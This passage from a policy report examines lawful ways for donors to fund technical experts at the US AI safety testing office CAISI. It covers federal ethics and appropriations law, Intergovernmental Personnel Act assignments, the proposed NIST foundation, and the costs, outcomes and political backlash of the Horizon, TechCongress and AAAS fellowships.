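Lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War departments, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and experience with national security work. But the president would still control CAISI in any of these departments.

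### What public staff can do that outsiders can't

Advocates of public funding can point out that CAISI kept testing models through a change of president, a change of name and the departure of three directors. Its staff can also work with other agencies on classified tests, which most outside researchers can't join.

AI companies can limit a private evaluator's access or stop using that evaluator. They could also withdraw from their voluntary agreements with CAISI, but they have more reason to stay on good terms with a government that can restrict sales of their models. CAISI's findings may also carry more weight than a report from an auditor the companies hired, because CAISI doesn't depend on their fees.

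CAISI's staff also advise other parts of government. For example, the office's agreement with the General Services Administration includes ways to measure how well AI tools work after agencies adopt them (Smith, 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). More money would pay for more of this work, even if the White House continued to ignore CAISI's advice on new models.

Permanent staff can build knowledge over many years. The physicist David Wineland won a Nobel Prize for work he did during 42 years at NIST, according to IFP. But temporary staff can also achieve a great deal. NIST hosts about 2,700 guest researchers, and Dan Shechtman was visiting in 1982 when he made the discovery that won him the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

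## How may a donor lawfully pay someone who works in government?

A donor who tops up the salary of a CAISI engineer commits a crime, and so does the engineer who accepts the money. But the donor can lawfully fund a nonprofit that employs an engineer and lends them to CAISI. Legality depends on who employs the expert and whether a statute allows the arrangement.

### What the law forbids

Section 209 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code bars anyone outside the federal government, except a state or local treasury, from paying an executive-branch employee for government work. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it is wilful. The ban applies even if the donor asks for nothing in return, because Congress wanted to stop officials from answering to two paymasters.

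The ban doesn't cover people who serve without government pay, or "special government employees", whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. A donor could therefore pay an AI researcher who advises CAISI two days a week. A charity may also cover some training costs for ordinary employees. Recruits may stay in a former employer's pension, health or stock bonus plan, though keeping shares in an AI company creates a different legal problem, explained below. Companies may also keep paying staff they lend to agencies under an exchange programme created in 2002. *Title 5* of the U.S. Code restricts that programme to people who work in information technology management, so it is little use to a philanthropist.

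The timing of a payment also matters. Boeing once gave lump sums to five executives who were leaving for lower-paid jobs at the Defense Department. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court held that this didn't violate section 209, because the executives received the money before they became government employees. A donor could in principle do the same for someone about to join CAISI, but would break the law by paying in instalments after the recruit's first day. Ethics rules can also bar an official for two years from matters involving a former employer that made a large payment of this kind.

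CAISI also needs legal authority to accept a donor's money and hire people with it. The Constitution gives Congress control of federal spending, and Congress would lose much of that control if agencies could turn to donors whenever it refused them money. GAO therefore treats outside money as an improper "augmentation" of an agency's appropriation unless a statute allows the agency to accept it.

Free labour is a similar problem because the Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to accept voluntary services except in emergencies or where another law permits it. Congress feared that volunteers would later claim back pay that it would have to fund. People can sometimes avoid the ban by agreeing in writing, before they start, never to claim payment.

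Sections 4941 and 4946 of the tax code also treat most payments from a private foundation to a "government official" as self-dealing. An official who knowingly accepts such a payment owes a tax of 10 per cent of the amount for each year until the payment is corrected, and a foundation manager who knowingly approves it can owe 5 per cent. The definition includes presidential appointees, officials paid at senior executive rates and congressional staff who earn at least $15,000 a year. It excludes many junior federal employees, but section 209 still covers them.

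A foundation can usually avoid this tax by giving to an independent public charity that selects and pays the fellows. The foundation must not earmark the grant for a named official or have an agreement that lets it influence which official the charity chooses. This is one reason money for AI fellows tends to pass through intermediaries such as Horizon. A foundation can therefore support "AI experts in government" but can't safely insist on a particular person who already works there.

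### The lawful routes

The table compares five ways to fund an expert. The last would be available at NIST only if Congress created a foundation for the agency.

| Route | Employer | Source of pay | Who directs the work | Main ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional fellowship | Usually a nonprofit or university | The nonprofit or its donors | The member's office or committee | House or Senate rules |
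| Personnel Act assignment | A university, eligible nonprofit or other public body | Employer, agency or both | The agency | Most federal conflict-of-interest laws |
| NIST guest researcher | An outside institution, or none | The institution or a fellowship | The researcher and a NIST host | Mainly the agreement with NIST |
| Gift to the agency | The agency | The agency, using the gift | The agency | All the rules for federal employees |
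| Fellowship from an agency's foundation | The foundation or another institution | The foundation's donors | The fellow and an agency host | The foundation's rules and the agency agreement |

### Congressional fellowships

Section 209 applies to the executive branch, so it doesn't stop a nonprofit from paying someone who works for a senator, but Congress has its own rules. Under Senate Rule 41, anyone who supervises an outside-paid worker for more than four weeks must tell the ethics committee who is paying and how much when the work begins, at the end of each quarter and when the work ends. An outside-paid worker who is full-time and stays more than 90 days in a calendar year must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

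House ethics guidance treats a fellowship mainly as education for the fellow. An office shouldn't use fellows to replace paid staff or give them work that benefits the organisation paying them. Someone on an AI company's payroll would therefore be a poor choice to work on AI bills. A nonprofit with no financial stake in AI companies avoids the most obvious conflict, but it would face a similar objection if it lobbied for CAISI's budget while paying a fellow who worked for an appropriator.

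A congressional fellow doesn't add to CAISI's staff but may help draft the bills and budget wording that determine how many staff it has.

### Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 is the main way for a privately paid expert to work full time in an executive agency. It lets universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits lend their employees to the agency. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), allows the agency to pay all, some or none of the cost. CAISI could therefore take on an expert whose whole salary came from a donor through an eligible nonprofit. The agency and the nonprofit need a written agreement but not OPM's approval. OPM advises that whoever benefits most should normally pay most, so an arrangement in which the agency pays nothing is harder to justify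 than one in which it shares the cost.

An AI company can't lend staff under this Act, and a nonprofit can only if one of its principal functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* requires the nonprofit to show the agency that it qualifies by submitting its founding documents and proof of its tax status. Once one agency certifies the nonprofit, others can rely on that decision.

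The expert must also have worked for the nonprofit for at least 90 days in a career position. An engineer who left OpenAI would have to spend about three months at the nonprofit or a university before starting at CAISI. OPM expects the engineer to have a job to return to, and the assignment ends immediately if the engineer leaves the lending employer. These conditions suit a professor on leave better than a fellow hired by a charity solely for placement in government.

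An assignment can last two years, with an extension of up to two more. After four continuous years, the person has to return to the lending employer for at least 12 months before taking another assignment. OPM tells agencies not to offer these people permanent jobs, because the Act isn't meant to help people change careers. A donor who hopes CAISI will hire fellows after a trial period should therefore expect them to apply through the usual hiring process.

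The Act doesn't seem to cover congressional offices, although some press coverage of AI fellowships has claimed that it does. The definition of a federal agency in *Title 5* of the U.S. Code lists several bodies that serve Congress, including the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but no member's office or committee. OPM may add "other similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office is not much like the bodies listed. Congressional fellowships are still lawful because House and Senate rules allow them.

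#### What an assigned expert may do

The lending employer keeps the expert on its payroll, but the agency directs the work. Someone on assignment to CAISI could lead a project, set its deadlines and divide tasks among federal staff, but OPM doesn't let people on assignment write annual performance ratings, discipline employees or reward them.

Agencies haven't always agreed on whether assigned experts may supervise federal employees. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) found that NASA let those in supervisory posts rate and reward federal employees, while the General Services Administration (GSA) didn't let assigned experts supervise at all. OPM's written guidance at the time said only that they could supervise. GAO asked OPM to clarify the guidance, and OPM agreed.

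Most federal ethics laws, including section 209, apply to assigned experts as if they were federal employees. The Act allows the lending employer to keep paying the experts' normal salary. But a donor who sent an expert a separate bonus for work at CAISI would probably violate section 209.

The conflict-of-interest law, section 208, may matter more to the best-qualified candidates. It bars people from working on a specific matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of their outside employer. A former OpenAI engineer who still owned OpenAI shares might have to sell them, or get a waiver, before testing the company's models. If the nonprofit that employs the engineer applied for a CAISI contract, the engineer couldn't help choose the winner. After leaving, the engineer would also be restricted from contacting the government for a new employer about some matters they had worked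 on. Energy Department officials told GAO that such restrictions had led some candidates to turn down assignments.

#### How agencies have used the Act

Agencies use these assignments much less than they could. GAO examined several agencies that it expected to be frequent users. From fiscal 2016 to 2020, the Army brought in 174 people, GSA 92, the Energy Department 70, NASA 54 and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA 33. In any one year, people on assignment made up less than 1 per cent of the civilian workforce at each of the Defense Department, the Energy Department, GSA and NASA.

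Officials at these agencies nevertheless valued the assignments. They told GAO that they could bring in experts faster than through ordinary hiring, often through people they already knew. DARPA used one assignment to bring in a manager for AI programmes, and its officials credited the project with major advances in voice recognition. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *IPA Toolkit* describes a federal team that has used the Act with dozens of universities and nonprofits to recruit evaluators and data scientists. The team's work differs from testing AI models, but its example shows that an office can rely on borrowed technical staff for much of its work.

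A donor could remove one of the obstacles GAO found by paying a university's share of the cost of lending a researcher, which NASA officials said some universities couldn't afford. Private money would help less with the problem DARPA reported, a salary limit that the agency had imposed itself. Officials at every agency GAO studied also said that many managers didn't know about the Act, and private money wouldn't change that.

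OPM doesn't have complete records of these assignments, so nobody can reliably count the experts working under the Act across the government. GAO recommended a better system in 2022, but OPM disagreed. Congress may require better records for AI. A bill by senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, would require an annual audit of "temporary fellows" who do work for an agency under the bill. The agency's inspector general would report how many there are, what they do and who pays them.

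The bill defines a temporary fellow as anyone who works for an agency without being a federal employee. Before a fellow starts AI work, the fellow and the agency head would both have to certify that the fellow won't perform "inherently governmental functions", meaning work that only public officials should do. Fellows could probably run tests and write up the results, but they couldn't decide which company gets a contract. The certificate would go to Congress and the White House budget office within 30 days.

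It is less clear whether the bill would cover people assigned under the Personnel Act, because they stay on an outside payroll but several laws treat them as federal employees. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the U.S. House draft by Obernolte and Trahan, also has a section on auditing temporary fellows. A donor planning placements for 2027 should assume that the source of the staff's pay will become public.

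### Guest researchers and gifts to NIST

NIST's guest researchers use its laboratories or work with its staff, usually while another institution pays them. NIST's governing statute expressly lets it accept research associates from industry, so these arrangements don't depend on an exception to the ban on voluntary services.

A university could use a donor's grant to pay a machine-learning researcher who spends a year at CAISI as a guest. This avoids federal hiring and the federal pay scale. But the guest has no official authority, and CAISI might restrict their access to unreleased models, which companies share under confidential agreements. According to IFP, NIST can't give guest researchers health insurance or pay for their work travel, so the university or the donor has to cover those costs.

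A donor can also give money to the government itself. The Secretary of Commerce may accept gifts that help the department's work, and must follow the donor's terms as closely as possible when using them. The money goes into a separate Treasury fund. If the secretary accepted a gift for CAISI, the office could use it to hire an ordinary federal employee, who could do official work.

However, the employee would earn a federal salary, so a gift would not narrow the pay gap. The donor would also depend on the Commerce Department to accept the money and then fill the post. A gift makes the most sense when CAISI has found someone willing to work at the federal rate but has no money for the position. It could also pay for computing or equipment, which would let CAISI spend more of its own budget on staff.

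### The proposed NIST foundation

The U.S. Senate's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* would create a nonprofit, the Foundation for Standards and Metrology, through which donors could support NIST's guest researchers without setting up their own fellowship. The foundation's board would have 11 voting members, none of whom could be Commerce Department employees, and NIST's director would sit on it without a vote. The Commerce Secretary, acting through the director, would appoint the first board, if possible from a list drawn up with the National Academies.

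The foundation could offer fellowships, stipends, health insurance, travel and housing to "NIST associates", which the bill defines as guest researchers, volunteers and other people NIST doesn't employ. Its sponsors, Coons, Young and colleagues, write in *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* that the foundation would also provide "funding and professional development opportunities" to help NIST recruit and keep its own researchers. But nothing in the bill suspends section 209, so the foundation couldn't top up an employee's salary. It could pay a visiting AI scientist $400,000 while a federal engineer working alongside them earned $195,200.

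IFP has suggested that the foundation place its fellows through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. This would give them a clearer position inside the agency than guests have, but they would first have to meet the 90-day requirement.

Several clauses limit what donors and fellows could do:

- The board must adopt "appropriate limits" on donors' power to decide how the foundation uses their money or who receives it.
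- The foundation must publish an annual report that names its donors and describes any restrictions on their gifts. Its yearly audit must include a full list of donors.
- Nobody on the board or staff, and no participant in the foundation's programmes, may have administrative control over a federal employee.
- Board members and staff must stay out of decisions that would affect their own finances or those of relatives and businesses in which they have an interest.

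The first clause matters most to a donor who cares about AI safety. The bill doesn't specify how strict the limits should be, so the board would decide whether a donor could reserve a gift for fellows at CAISI. If the board refused, the money might pay for quantum researchers or travel to standards meetings instead. A donor could ask to see the board's policy before giving.

The foundation could also transfer money to NIST, and NIST could give the foundation between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year towards its work. Within a year of its creation, the foundation would have to give Congress a plan to support itself financially within five years.

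The bill has made little progress. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 8673, the EPIC Act* (2024) records that the committee approved an earlier version in June 2024, but that version didn't become law before that Congress ended. Sponsors from both parties reintroduced the bill in both chambers on 1 April 2025. The House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2582* (2025), went to the science committee, and the Senate version went to the Commerce Committee. As of June 2026, *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (2025), a page on the unofficial tracker Congress Docket, showed no further action on the Senate bill.

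The science committee had chances to take up the House bill in 2026, but it wasn't among the AI bills that Roll Call listed after the June session on CAISI, or the three in the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup of H.R. 3168, H.R. 8437, and H.R. 9326* (2026) a month later. Neither chamber appears to have passed it. Like the CAISI bill, it will expire in early January unless it becomes law first.

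Supporters could try again in the new Congress. Google, several AI policy groups and four former NIST directors have endorsed the bill, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to foster public-private partnerships for NIST reintroduced in House, Senate* reports that the committee approved the 2024 version by voice vote. The bill has attracted little open opposition, so the problem seems to be that few members consider it urgent.

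Congress could also make private pay less necessary. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a broad House AI bill would authorize $300 million for CAISI over three years and let it hire technical experts at salaries above the usual limits. Democrats, labour groups and AI safety advocates have criticised the bill because it would also override state AI laws.

### How well other agencies' foundations have worked

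The CDC Foundation shows how useful such a body can be in an emergency. Congress authorised it in 1992 to support the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and let the agency's director accept its money and voluntary services. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* says the CDC Foundation has raised $2.2 billion since 1995 for 1,400 programmes. Langevin's article gives $1.6 billion, but either sum is far larger than CAISI's budget.

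The foundation opened its emergency fund in January 2020, two months before the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. It raised nearly $600 million, which paid for protective equipment and more than 3,000 temporary health workers. A NIST foundation could use the same approach to bring in testers when a new AI model shows unexpected abilities, without waiting for the next spending bill. It would probably raise much less, because an AI incident is unlikely to attract as many donors as the pandemic did.

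IFP reports that foundations of this kind have raised an average of $67 for each dollar the government contributed. The federal contribution is a small subsidy for running costs. The ratio doesn't account for how much the donors would have given to similar work anyway, so it doesn't measure the return on philanthropic money.

The foundations have also had trouble with donors who had a stake in the results. The CDC Foundation drew criticism for accepting money from Coca-Cola for research on obesity and diet. In 2015 the National Football League withdrew from a $16 million commitment to research on brain injuries after the National Institutes of Health (NIH) chose a scientist the league didn't want. An investigation found that the NIH had protected its selection process, but that staff at the NIH's foundation, who managed the relationship, had been too reluctant to confront the league.

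An AI company could put similar pressure on CAISI. Suppose it promised to fund ten fellows for three years, and in the first year they found a serious weakness in its newest model. The company could withdraw its funding without asking anyone to change a finding. The EPIC Act would make the company's name public but wouldn't stop it from withdrawing. The foundation could protect itself by collecting all three years' funding before the first fellow started, or by refusing to let companies whose models CAISI tests fund model testing.

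The second rule would leave CAISI's fellows more dependent on philanthropists, who may have strong views about AI risk. Philanthropists have less money at stake in any single test result than a company does, but they could still favour fellows who share their opinions. An independent selection panel would help with both kinds of donor.

A foundation can't prevent conflicts of interest if agency staff deal with donors without its knowledge. In 2018 the NIH cancelled a $100 million study of moderate drinking after finding that its own employees had colluded with the alcohol industry and deliberately kept the NIH's foundation uninformed. A review suggested that better screening might have let the foundation discover the problem.

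The Federation of American Scientists recommends stricter rules than those in the EPIC Act. Donors would have to disclose their interests in any project they wanted to fund, could not remain anonymous in the foundation's reports and would have no say in how the project was run. The foundation would also tell donors that a gift does not entitle them to a particular project. That last rule would protect NIST's independence, but it would make the foundation less attractive to a donor who only wants to fund AI safety.

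Even if Congress passed the EPIC Act early in 2027, fellows might not arrive for years. Congress authorised a foundation for the Energy Department in August 2022, and the department appointed the first board in May 2024. The NIH's foundation took six years to open after Congress created it in 1990. A donor who wants experts at CAISI in 2027 will have to use a university or an existing nonprofit.

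### Secondments to the British civil service

Britain has no close equivalent of section 209, so a donor can more easily help pay for an expert at UK AISI. The usual method is a secondment, in which a university, charity or company lends an employee to a government department. The lender keeps the person on its payroll, the department directs the work, and the two agree how to share the cost. A donor could cover the lender's share with a grant.

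The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, allows departments to take people on secondment for up to two years without an open competition. Secondees must declare conflicts of interest and are expected to meet the civil service's standards of integrity and impartiality. Unlike the American Act, this system lets AI companies lend their own staff. UK AISI would need to keep those staff away from tests of their employer's models and from confidential information about its competitors.

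## What do fellowships and placements cost, and what do they achieve?

A year of work by a fellow from the Horizon Institute for Public Service cost donors roughly $200,000 in 2024. About a third of that went on recruitment, training and other overheads. By Horizon's own count, over 90 per cent of former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government. But Horizon recruits mainly for policy work, so a donor who wants more engineers testing models at CAISI would need to fund a different kind of placement.

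### How Horizon's fellowship works

Horizon began as a trial inside Open Philanthropy. Its founder, Remco Zwetsloot, explains in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had been hiring for a think tank at Georgetown University and found it risky to take on technical experts with no policy experience. Open Philanthropy provided $2,869,940 for the first 15 fellows in 2022. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Horizon then became a separate charity.

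The largest grant since then, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, who also fund Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Horizon's total income for those years was slightly less, $29.4 million, so the list may count some money twice. Three of the four largest sources are donor-advised funds, which pass on other people's gifts, so the tax records don't show who originally gave the money.

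Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the steps for the 2027 class. Applicants answer written questions, have interviews, provide references, and do a short paid work test. From January to March, those selected train part-time in how the government works and how to write for policymakers. In April and May they approach the offices they want to join, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. Horizon pays them once they start work, usually in the summer, but the host office directs their work.

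Most fellows serve 12 months and can renew for a second year. Junior fellows serve six months at first and can go only to think tanks. Horizon reports that nearly all fellows find a placement and most choose between several offers.

More than 80 fellows had taken up full-time placements by early 2026, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. In *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. If that count is complete, fewer than one in five fellows went to Congress.

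### TechCongress and the AAAS fellowships

Horizon copied much of its design from two older programmes. TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress and committees. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places scientists and engineers across the federal government.

| | Horizon | TechCongress | AAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 2022 | 2016 | 1973 |
| Fellows so far | More than 80 | Nearly 140 | About 4,000 |
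| Size of a recent class | About 20 (estimate) | 15 in 2026 | 148 in 2025–26 |
| Hosts | Agencies, Congress and think tanks | Congress | Mostly agencies |
| Usual first term | 12 months | 10 months for early-career fellows | 12 months |
| Main source of pay | Private donors | Private donors | Host agencies and scientific societies |

The AAAS programme has shrunk. ASU News' *7 ASU graduate alumni earn placements in prestigious science policy program* (2021) reports 284 fellows for 2021–22. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) reports 148 for 2025–26, of whom 102 were in the executive branch and 38 in Congress.

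Cuts at the host agencies probably explain part of the fall. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) hosted 133 fellows between 2018 and 2022 and paid for them through a contractor, according to its *2018-2022 Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report*. The Trump administration has since closed the agency. An agency under pressure can drop fellows it pays for as easily as it can freeze hiring. Private funding avoids that problem, though the agency still has to want the fellow.

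### What a year of a fellow's work costs

The first class cost about $191,000 per fellow ($2,869,940 divided by 15). Four of the 15 were junior fellows. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* describes the next round, in which junior fellows serve a first term of six months and everyone else serves 12 months. If the first class served the same terms and nobody renewed, the money paid for 13 years of work at about $221,000 per year. If it also covered renewals, the cost per year was lower.

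Horizon's tax returns allow a second estimate. Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists expenses of $5.24 million for 2024. If the total of 80 includes the first 15, Horizon placed about 65 people in its next three classes, or about 22 a year. The 2024 spending then works out to a cost of $238,000 per person-year if fellows stay one year on average (22 person-years), or $159,000 if they stay 18 months (33 person-years).

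Fellows in the 2026 class receive $113,000 a year, plus $15,000 for health care and $3,000 for professional development, according to *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Subtracting that $131,000 leaves overheads of $28,000 to $107,000 per person-year. The $28,000 is too low, because Grantable lists six Horizon staff who together earned about $800,000 in 2024, or $24,000 for each of 33 person-years. That would leave only $4,000 for other staff, training, travel and rent, or slightly more if some fellows were juniors on lower pay.

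The evidence better fits a total of about $200,000, including $70,000 for overheads. Some of the overheads also paid for other work, such as workshops and a careers website. Horizon has since added a separate programme for people moving into AI policy (the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026)), so later tax returns will be harder to use for this kind of estimate.

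Placements now cost more because Horizon has raised its pay. In July 2026 it also started an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for experienced people who can join executive-branch offices quickly (Ogar 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). The next table assumes that overheads stay at $70,000 and that rapid response fellows get the same $17,000 for benefits as other fellows.

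| Placement | Annual pay | Benefits and allowances | Estimated total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow, 2027 | $130,000 | $23,000 | $223,000 |
| Senior fellow, 2027 | From $190,000 | $23,000 | From $283,000 |
| Rapid response fellow | $170,000 to $200,000 or more | $17,000 | $257,000 to $287,000 or more |
| Rapid response senior fellow | From $250,000 | $17,000 | From $337,000 |

Most of these totals are below $350,000, IFP's estimate of the cost of a technical employee at CAISI, but they exclude what the host spends on supervision, equipment and office space.

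TechCongress pays less. Its early-career fellows for 2027 will receive $65,000 over ten months and up to $10,750 in allowances, before any overheads (TechCongress' *the Congressional innovation Fellowship*). Its mid-career fellows received $96,720 a year in 2026 (TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*).

AAAS's *Who We Are* gives a yearly budget of more than $16 million for over 250 fellows. That is about $64,000 each, which is probably too little to cover all their pay.

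### What fellows have gone on to do

Horizon's self-reported retention rate of over 90 per cent includes fellows in policy jobs outside government. TechCongress's self-reported rate of over two-thirds includes only fellows who stay in the public sector, so the gap between the two doesn't show that Horizon does better.

TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) also reports that 35 of the program's 130 fellows had become full-time congressional staff by December 2025, a figure outsiders can check more easily. Of the five fellows who most recently made that move, one advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls, and another works on export controls for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Horizon's former fellows include staff at the State and War departments and at a national commission on biotechnology.

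It is harder to find out what fellows changed while in office. The Washington Examiner found that one Horizon fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

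A few fellows have described their work on bills. A Stanford student on a summer placement helped a Senate committee finalise an AI bill, S.4495, according to Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy*. She worked in a team, as congressional staff usually do, so nobody could say how the bill would have differed without her.

### What evaluators have found

*TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018) is the most detailed outside study of these programmes, though it is small. The consultant David Shorr interviewed ten TechCongress fellows and seven of their supervisors. Seven fellows had used letters from members of Congress to press agencies or companies, six had worked on hearings, and only two had worked on bills. Supervisors found fellows especially useful in meetings with lobbyists, because the fellows could tell when a technical claim was wrong.

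Fellows could take on serious work within a month or two. One admitted that at first he had probably made more work for his colleagues than he saved them.

Shorr designed the study with the programme's founder and did not set out to judge performance. He put his suggestions for improving the programme in a confidential report. He had no comparison group, such as offices that had asked for a fellow but not received one.

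USAID's report on its AAAS fellows has a similar weakness. It draws on surveys of fellows and on visits in which programme managers asked supervisors how satisfied they were. The feedback was very positive, but the contractor and AAAS, which ran the programme, collected it themselves.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, makes the best-known outside case for funding Horizon. It argues that government needs outside help because its hiring is slow and fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs join government. Its *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports interviews with several current and former fellows and other people in Washington policy. All the fellows interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. By then, every fellow who had finished had stayed in policy or public service.

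Founders Pledge cautions that it is too early to be confident about the effect on careers. Its interviews are limited evidence, because people who have just received a paid fellowship and a good job are likely to praise the organisation that arranged both.

The charity also argues that Horizon can put more money to use without displacing other funders. Horizon's accounts give some reason to doubt this. In 2024 it received $13.1 million, spent $5.2 million and ended the year with $19.9 million, enough for almost four years at that rate of spending. Higher pay and the new programmes may have used up much of the reserve since then. A donor could ask for the current reserve and for how many good applicants Horizon turned away for lack of money.

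Horizon could produce much better evidence from its own records. It gives applicants a work test, so it could compare the later careers of applicants it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected. If most of the rejected group also reached government within two years, the 90 per cent figure would be weak evidence that the fellowship made a difference.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Some fellows would have worked in government without help. Open Philanthropy's short biographies of the first class show that three of the five people it placed in Congress and agencies had already worked for a federal agency or contractor. One had been a paralegal at the Federal Trade Commission, and another had worked on arms control at the State Department. The fellowship probably made more difference to the computational physicist who left the chipmaker Nvidia to work for Senator Martin Heinrich.

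Suppose a third of fellows would have found a similar government job anyway. A donor who pays $223,000 per fellow-year then spends about $335,000 for each year worked by someone who wouldn't otherwise have been in government. If that person stays for three more years on a public salary, the cost falls to about $84,000 a year. Retention therefore affects the value of a fellowship more than stipend size does.

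This calculation assumes that the office would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. An office that has a fellow at no cost may put off filling a vacancy. Shorr describes a fellow who covered a departing colleague's work until the office found a replacement, which helped the office but made the vacancy less urgent.

Two of the five TechCongress fellows who became staff in 2025 are legislative assistants with broad portfolios that include trade. Their offices would probably have hired somebody for those posts anyway, so the programme may have changed who got the job without adding a staff member. The Senate homeland security committee's new "technical policy advisor" seems more likely to have been hired for technical skill.

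There is also evidence that fellows do work that would otherwise go undone. One of Horizon's first fellows helped run the health department's free COVID test and mask programme, in a new office that Zwetsloot said might otherwise have struggled to find staff.

Recent federal cuts make fellows less likely to take the place of employees, because an agency that can't hire isn't choosing between the two. The number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell by 12 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to APS News' *Federal science workforce declines sharply under Trump* (2026). But the same cuts leave fewer permanent jobs for fellows when their terms end.

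### Policy staff and model testers

Horizon describes its placements as "full-time policy roles" and welcomes historians and lawyers as well as engineers. According to Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes*, in 2025 it placed an economics graduate with the House Energy and Commerce Committee as an AI policy fellow. About six of the first 15 fellows had advanced training in computing, machine learning or computational physics, and four of those six went to think tanks.

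TechCongress recruits technologists but asks for only "some technical ability". Its *Where They're Serving* lists AI in the portfolios of nine of its 15 fellows for 2026, and none of the 15 tests AI models. One fellow told Shorr that he had succeeded in Congress because he was "an activist more than a technologist".

A policy fellow in the Senate can't do a CAISI tester's job but can still help CAISI. One of the 2026 fellows works for Senator Rounds, who helped win CAISI its first $10 million.

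The AI Rapid Response Fellowship comes closest to meeting that need. It seeks people with experience in AI evaluations, cybersecurity or building AI systems, and expects some to be "deeply technical". It ordinarily pays $170,000 to $200,000 or more, which is near the top of CAISI's advertised range. Senior fellows start well above that range, but still below what AI companies advertise.

Higher pay may also reduce retention. Zwetsloot argued in 2023 that a fellowship shouldn't pay so much that it attracts people who would refuse a normal government salary afterwards. That makes sense for people starting a career in public service. CAISI might still want an expert tester who stays only a year, but the donor would then have to keep paying for replacements.

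A donor who supports Horizon can't be sure that any fellows will join CAISI, because fellows choose which hosts to approach. Horizon also refuses money from donors who want to use its fellows to influence particular policies. A donor who wants testers could ask how many rapid response fellows have joined CAISI and what they do there. Waiting for security clearances may delay the most sensitive work. At USAID, some fellows still didn't have clearances shortly before the contract ended.

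The UK government has announced a 12-month fellowship specifically for AI engineers, backed by a $1 million grant from Meta to the Alan Turing Institute. The fellows build tools for public services, using open-source models such as Meta's own Llama. The scheme suggests that private donors can fund engineers to work in government for a year, but Meta chose a purpose that suits its business.

### Fixed terms paid by government

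The US government runs its own fellowships, which need no philanthropic money. The General Services Administration chose 17 Presidential Innovation Fellows in 2026 for year-long posts at ten agencies, including NIST, according to Nextgov's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026). In December 2025 the administration also announced the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists for terms of up to two years.

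These schemes weaken the case for private fellowships where both would supply the same people. But the schemes' fellows earn federal salaries, and the administration decides where they work. Most agencies want help with software and public services, and 17 people spread across ten agencies can't form a testing team for CAISI.

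## What political backlash has each option provoked?

In AI policy, both options have so far brought mainly bad publicity, but backlash has done serious damage in other fields. After Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan gave about $420 million to help run the 2020 US election, more than half the states banned or restricted private money for election offices. For a donor who pays for government experts, the possibility of a legislature ending the practice is therefore a greater concern than a hostile article.

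### Politico's investigation of Horizon

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, still the best-known attack on paying government AI staff directly. Politico reported that Horizon was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's main partners on AI bills, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

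Politico also reported links between Horizon's first funder, Open Philanthropy, and AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. One of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

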